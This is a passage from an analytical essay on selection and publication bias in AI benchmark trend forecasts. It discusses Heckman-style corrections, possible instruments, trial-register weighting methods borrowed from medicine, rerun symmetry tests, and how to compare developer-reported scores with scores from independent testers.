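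Whitfill's factor of nine doesn't belong in the ranking, because it concerns the causes of progress and has little effect on a forecast that assumes past growth continues. In forecasts of typical attempts, the level bias could be the largest error, but nobody has counted the unpublished attempts. In forecasts of the full frontier, one private model could cause more error than everything in the table.

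A change in when companies release their models could also be mistaken for a change in the pace of progress. Suppose the true frontier had kept rising by 0.352 units a year after April 2024, and companies had begun releasing their models sooner. The delay before release would have had to shrink by about a year and a half to produce the faster published trend through late 2025. Companies would then have been holding back their best models for at least that long in early 2024, which seems unlikely, so most of the acceleration was probably real.

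## What data would make the correction usable

Heckman's method needs a list of attempts that includes the unpublished ones. It works much better with an instrument, a variable that affects whether a score is published but not the score itself. Benchmark forecasters have neither, but for released models, outside testers have already collected many of the scores that developers might have left out.

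### Candidate instruments

Howe's fits to Papers with Code data had no instrument, but Howe suggests two possible ones in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*: conference page limits and dataset release dates.

A page limit doesn't change how well a finished system performs, but teams choose where to submit, and a team with many good results may prefer a conference that has room for them. A forecaster could reduce this problem by comparing papers from before and after one conference changed its limit, using a second conference with an unchanged limit to account for other changes over the same period.

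The larger problem is that page limits probably have little effect on whether a paper appears, because an author who runs out of space drops a table or moves it to an appendix. Page limits might therefore help explain which benchmarks a paper reports, which is what Howe modelled, but not which attempts become papers.

The correction needs much more data when the instrument has only a small effect on publication. Suppose scores vary around the trend by 4 points and ρσ, the strength of selection, is 2 points. If the instrument changes the published share from 50% to 16%, about 50 published scores in each group are enough to estimate ρσ with a standard error of 1 point. If it changes the share only from 50% to 45%, reaching the same precision takes about 4,000 published scores in each group.

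Dataset release dates strongly affect reporting, since no paper can report a score on a dataset that doesn't exist yet. But on a single benchmark, the time since release is the paper's date minus a constant. The date is already in the outcome equation, so the time since release adds no information.

Pooling benchmarks with different release dates would break that exact link, but a benchmark's age probably affects scores directly. Teams tune their systems to familiar tests, and questions from older tests can leak into training data. The developer of GLM-5.2 placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. But CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a new software benchmark that CAISI wrote.

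Conference deadlines come at roughly the same time each year. If a team misses one, a rival may beat its score before the next, which makes publication less likely. But deadlines also affect scores, because a rushed team stops tuning its system early, while a team that waits gains months of extra work. An unexpected extension of a few days would affect scores less, but it would probably change few publication decisions.

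A change in a company's disclosure policy could affect publication suddenly and strongly. If the company became more selective halfway through a series, the inverse Mills ratio λ would shift in a step instead of following a nearly straight line. Adding λ to the regression would then roughly double the standard error of the slope, compared with a nearly tenfold increase when the published share rises smoothly.

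A company may become secretive because its newest models are unusually strong or because they are disappointing. In either case its disclosure policy depends on the scores, so a change in that policy is a poor instrument. A disclosure law that applied to only some companies would be a better one, provided it didn't also change how they built their models.

Reviewer strictness looks like a more promising instrument than any of these. Reviewers vary in strictness, and which ones a paper gets is partly luck. Conferences assign them after the team has submitted its scores, so their strictness can't affect those scores. But a forecaster would need confidential records of rejected papers, and the instrument would work only for papers that teams submitted. If AI resembles social science, most missing results were never submitted.

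### What medicine gained from registers

A register would list benchmark attempts before anyone knows their results. The forecaster's data would then be censored rather than truncated, because unpublished attempts would still have a row but no score.

Medicine already has such registers. Since 2005, a group of leading medical journals has required researchers to register clinical trials in advance, and *Publication Bias in Recent Meta-Analyses* reports that the US drug regulator has required results to be registered since 2007. The entry for an unpublished trial often has no result but usually gives the planned number of patients.

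That one number can be enough to fit a selection model. In *Using clinical trial registries to inform Copas selection model for publication bias*, Huang, Komukai and colleagues (2020) added unpublished trials to the Copas model, which adapts Heckman's model for combining studies. Each unpublished trial contributes the probability that a trial of its size would stay unpublished. They could then estimate all the model's parameters, including the error correlation ρ.

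Huang, Morikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Adjusting for publication bias in meta-analysis via inverse probability weighting*, instead use the same information to weight each published trial by one over its chance of publication. A published trial that had a 25% chance therefore counts as four trials. They assume that this chance depends on the trial's result divided by its standard error, and estimate it by requiring the weighted published trials to match the register in both the total number of trials and the sum of the square roots of their sizes.

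The weights here can undo selection on results because they depend on the result itself. Weighting failed badly in Howe's experiments, but those weights depended only on facts known before the result.

### The same calculation for benchmarks

A benchmark version could use planned computing budgets in place of patient numbers. In a hypothetical example, a register lists 100 attempts with small budgets and 100 with large ones. Teams publish 10 records and 18 other scores from the small-budget group, and 40 records and 12 other scores from the large-budget group. Let a be the number of attempts that each published record represents, and b the number that each other published score represents. The weighted totals must match the register:

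10a + 18b = 100
40a + 12b = 100

The solution is a = 1 and b = 5, so teams publish every record and one in five of their other scores. If records average 84% and other scores average 70%, the plain average of the published scores is 78.75%. Counting each published non-record five times lowers this to 73.5%, the average for all 200 attempts. Repeating the calculation for each year would give a corrected trend.

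The calculation works because budgets affect how often attempts set records but are assumed to affect publication only through the score. This is the reverse of an instrument, which would affect publication without directly affecting the score. The assumption would fail if, for example, reviewers favoured low-budget methods.

### How well does the weighting work?

Huang, Morikawa and colleagues tried their weighting method on 73 antidepressant trials for which the US drug regulator had results. Researchers had published only 50 of them. The drugs' average advantage over placebo was 0.344 standard deviations in all 73 trials and 0.409 in the published ones. Using the published results and only the sizes of the other 23 trials, the method gave estimates between 0.330 and 0.339.

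The correction slightly overcorrected for the bias. It was also imprecise, since its widest 95% interval, 0.219 to 0.419, included the uncorrected average. An older method that used only the published trials gave about 0.356, roughly as close to the true figure. The benefit of the register was clearer in simulations, where the weighting method always produced an estimate but the older method failed to do so about 20% of the time.

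The weighting method still depends on the assumed formula for publication, a weakness Hu and colleagues also point out. In the simulations, using a wrong formula could leave considerable bias, though less than making no correction. For a heart drug with 12 published and 3 unpublished trials, the results suggested selection under one formula and almost none under a similar one. Results for a benchmark with ten published records would probably also depend on the choice of formula.

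### What an AI register would record

*Impact of searching clinical trials registers in systematic reviews* distinguishes trials that are never published from published trials that omit some outcomes. An AI register would similarly need to list every attempt and every benchmark each team planned to use.

| Field | Use in the correction |
|---|---|
| Registration date, before the final test | Shows that the entry didn't depend on the result |
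| Planned benchmarks, versions and metrics | Reveals scores left out of a published paper |
| Planned computing budget | Helps estimate how publication depends on the score |
| Type of developer | Allows universities and companies to select differently |
| Number of versions to be tested | Shows how many chances the team had to get lucky |
| Test set-up | Makes scores comparable |
| Outcome: published, abandoned or unfinished | Separates hidden results from unfinished work |

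Deciding what to register is harder in AI than in medicine, because a clinical trial takes months to prepare, while a researcher can try a new training setting in an afternoon. A register could include only systems that a team planned to run on the final test, but it would then miss ideas that failed earlier.

Enforcement is another problem. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) says that many trials remain unregistered or are registered late despite the journals' rule. AI conferences could impose a similar rule on their authors, but companies can announce a model without going through a conference.

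Benchmarks with secret answers offer an easier option. Teams have to send their systems or answers to the benchmark's operator, who can log every submission automatically. The log would include each attempt's score, so those attempts would need no statistical correction. The operator would only have to release the private scores, perhaps after a delay and without names.

### Rerunning published systems

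Forecasters could also learn about the publication rule by retesting published systems. Andrews and Kasy prove in *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias* (2019) that repeated experiments can reveal how publication depends on a result, even without a list of unpublished studies.

Rerunning published systems can show how much publication favors record scores. If two equally precise experiments measure the same thing, a high result followed by a low one should be as common as the reverse. Selection breaks this symmetry when only the first result affects publication. If testers reran a large set of published systems, they might find 40 cases where the original score beat the record of the time and the rerun didn't, and 8 where the reverse happened. That would imply that record scores were five times as likely to be published as other scores.

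The method can provide only this ratio. It can't show whether teams publish 100% of records and 20% of other scores, or 10% and 2%. But the ratio is enough to correct an average. In the budget example, counting each non-record five times gives 73.5% whichever pair of percentages is right.

Andrews and Kasy applied the method to 18 economics experiments that another team had repeated. They estimated that statistically insignificant results were 2.9% as likely to be published as significant ones. The standard error was 2.8 percentage points, so the selection was clearly strong but its exact strength was uncertain. To correct a trend, a forecaster would also need to know whether this ratio had changed over time, which would require enough reruns from several years.

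Their other method needs no reruns but requires studies that differ in precision. Without selection, imprecise studies should show the same results as precise ones plus extra noise, so any gap in the imprecise results shows which results are missing. On the economics data, this method gave a similar estimate, 3.8%. The method assumes that precise studies don't measure systematically larger or smaller effects.

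That assumption is doubtful for benchmarks. All systems usually answer the same questions, so precision varies mainly with the number of repeated runs. Teams that can afford many runs probably also have better systems.

Reruns are more promising, but they must use the original set-up. According to gu-log's blog post *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), GPT-5.1 scored 68% in Epoch AI's test and 76.3% in OpenAI's, mostly because the software around the model differed. Under the symmetry method, that difference would look like selection. Reusing the same questions also repeats any luck in how they were chosen, so the best reruns would use new questions of equal difficulty.

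Existing papers contain few suitable reruns. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights. Eight included a test by a third party, and eight reran all the rival models under one set-up. Twenty-two copied at least some comparison scores from other reports. Reruns by rivals can also be selective, because a company has a reason to publish the ones in which its competitors do badly.

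### Scores from outside testers

Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis run released models themselves and publish the scores whether or not the developers reported any. A forecaster can use these scores directly, without modelling how developers choose what to report, but still needs to check the source of each score, because Epoch AI's capabilities index combines its own tests with outside leaderboards and developers' figures.

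Outside testers can reach only models that are available to them, and they may skip obscure ones.

Several comparisons already match outside scores with developers' scores for the same models. Epoch AI compared its own scores on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond with reported scores for the best models of eight developers and found no significant difference for any model. One of the eight reported scores came from a third party. The other seven were on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's, with a rough 95% interval from −1 to 3, so a small upward bias is still possible.

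The largest comparison, SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) by Sam Donahue, found a bigger gap. Across 194 matched pairs of scores, developers' figures were 5.0 points higher on average (95% interval 3.5 to 6.6). The study used language models to match model and benchmark names, and its own audit listed 27 methodological issues. SPAR's *How We Built This* calls a gap of 0.2 points typical, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.0.

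These comparisons measure the gap between developers' scores and outside scores for the same model, but not the effect of missing scores. None of them shows whether the gap has changed over time.

### A comparison that would separate level from slope

A forecaster could measure both effects by fitting three trend lines to one benchmark over the same dates. GPQA Diamond from 2023 to 2025 would be a good choice because Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that developers' scores on it match independent runs even though testers use different prompts and settings.

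1. Choose an outside tester and list every model it ran with a fixed set-up, including models whose developers reported no score.
2. Fit a line to the outside scores of all these models, by release date.
3. Fit a second line to the outside scores of only the models whose developers reported a score.
4. Fit a third line to the developers' own scores for those same models.

The results might look like this hypothetical example.

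| Scores behind the line | Mid-2023 | Mid-2025 | Yearly rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside scores, all models | 40 | 70 | 15 |
| Outside scores, models with a developer's score | 43 | 75 | 16 |
| Developers' own scores | 44 | 78 | 17 |

The first two lines share the same tester and set-up, so the gap between them comes from missing scores. It grows from 3 to 5 points, so selective reporting makes the trend too high, and too steep by one point a year. The gap between the last two lines comes from how developers test their models and which runs they report. It grows from 1 to 3 points, which adds another point a year to the trend.

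If the two lines were parallel, the gap between them would reflect bias in the level of scores but not in the rate of progress. If the gap shrank over time, developers' reporting would have made progress look too slow. The forecaster should repeat the comparison in logits, where the pattern may differ.

Existing data may be nearly enough to compare developers' scores with outside scores. The seven gaps that Epoch AI measured on GPQA Diamond have a standard deviation of about 1 point. If that spread is typical, we could estimate the yearly change in the gap with a standard error of about 0.2 points from 30 models spread over three years. But some gaps are larger. Epoch AI measured 55% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for which its developer had reported 65%. In SPAR's data, the gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points, so even 194 pairs spread over three years would leave a standard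 error of 0.9 points a year.

Few scores are missing on a popular benchmark, so their effect would be harder to estimate but also smaller. If developers reported scores for 90% of models, and models released at about the same time varied by 10 points, the missing scores would bias the estimated level by at most about 2 points.

Testing before release would extend the data to some private models. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that independent organisations run all the benchmark tests that companies report when they release a model. If the testers also kept the scores of models that companies later shelved, forecasters could include those models in the full-frontier trend.
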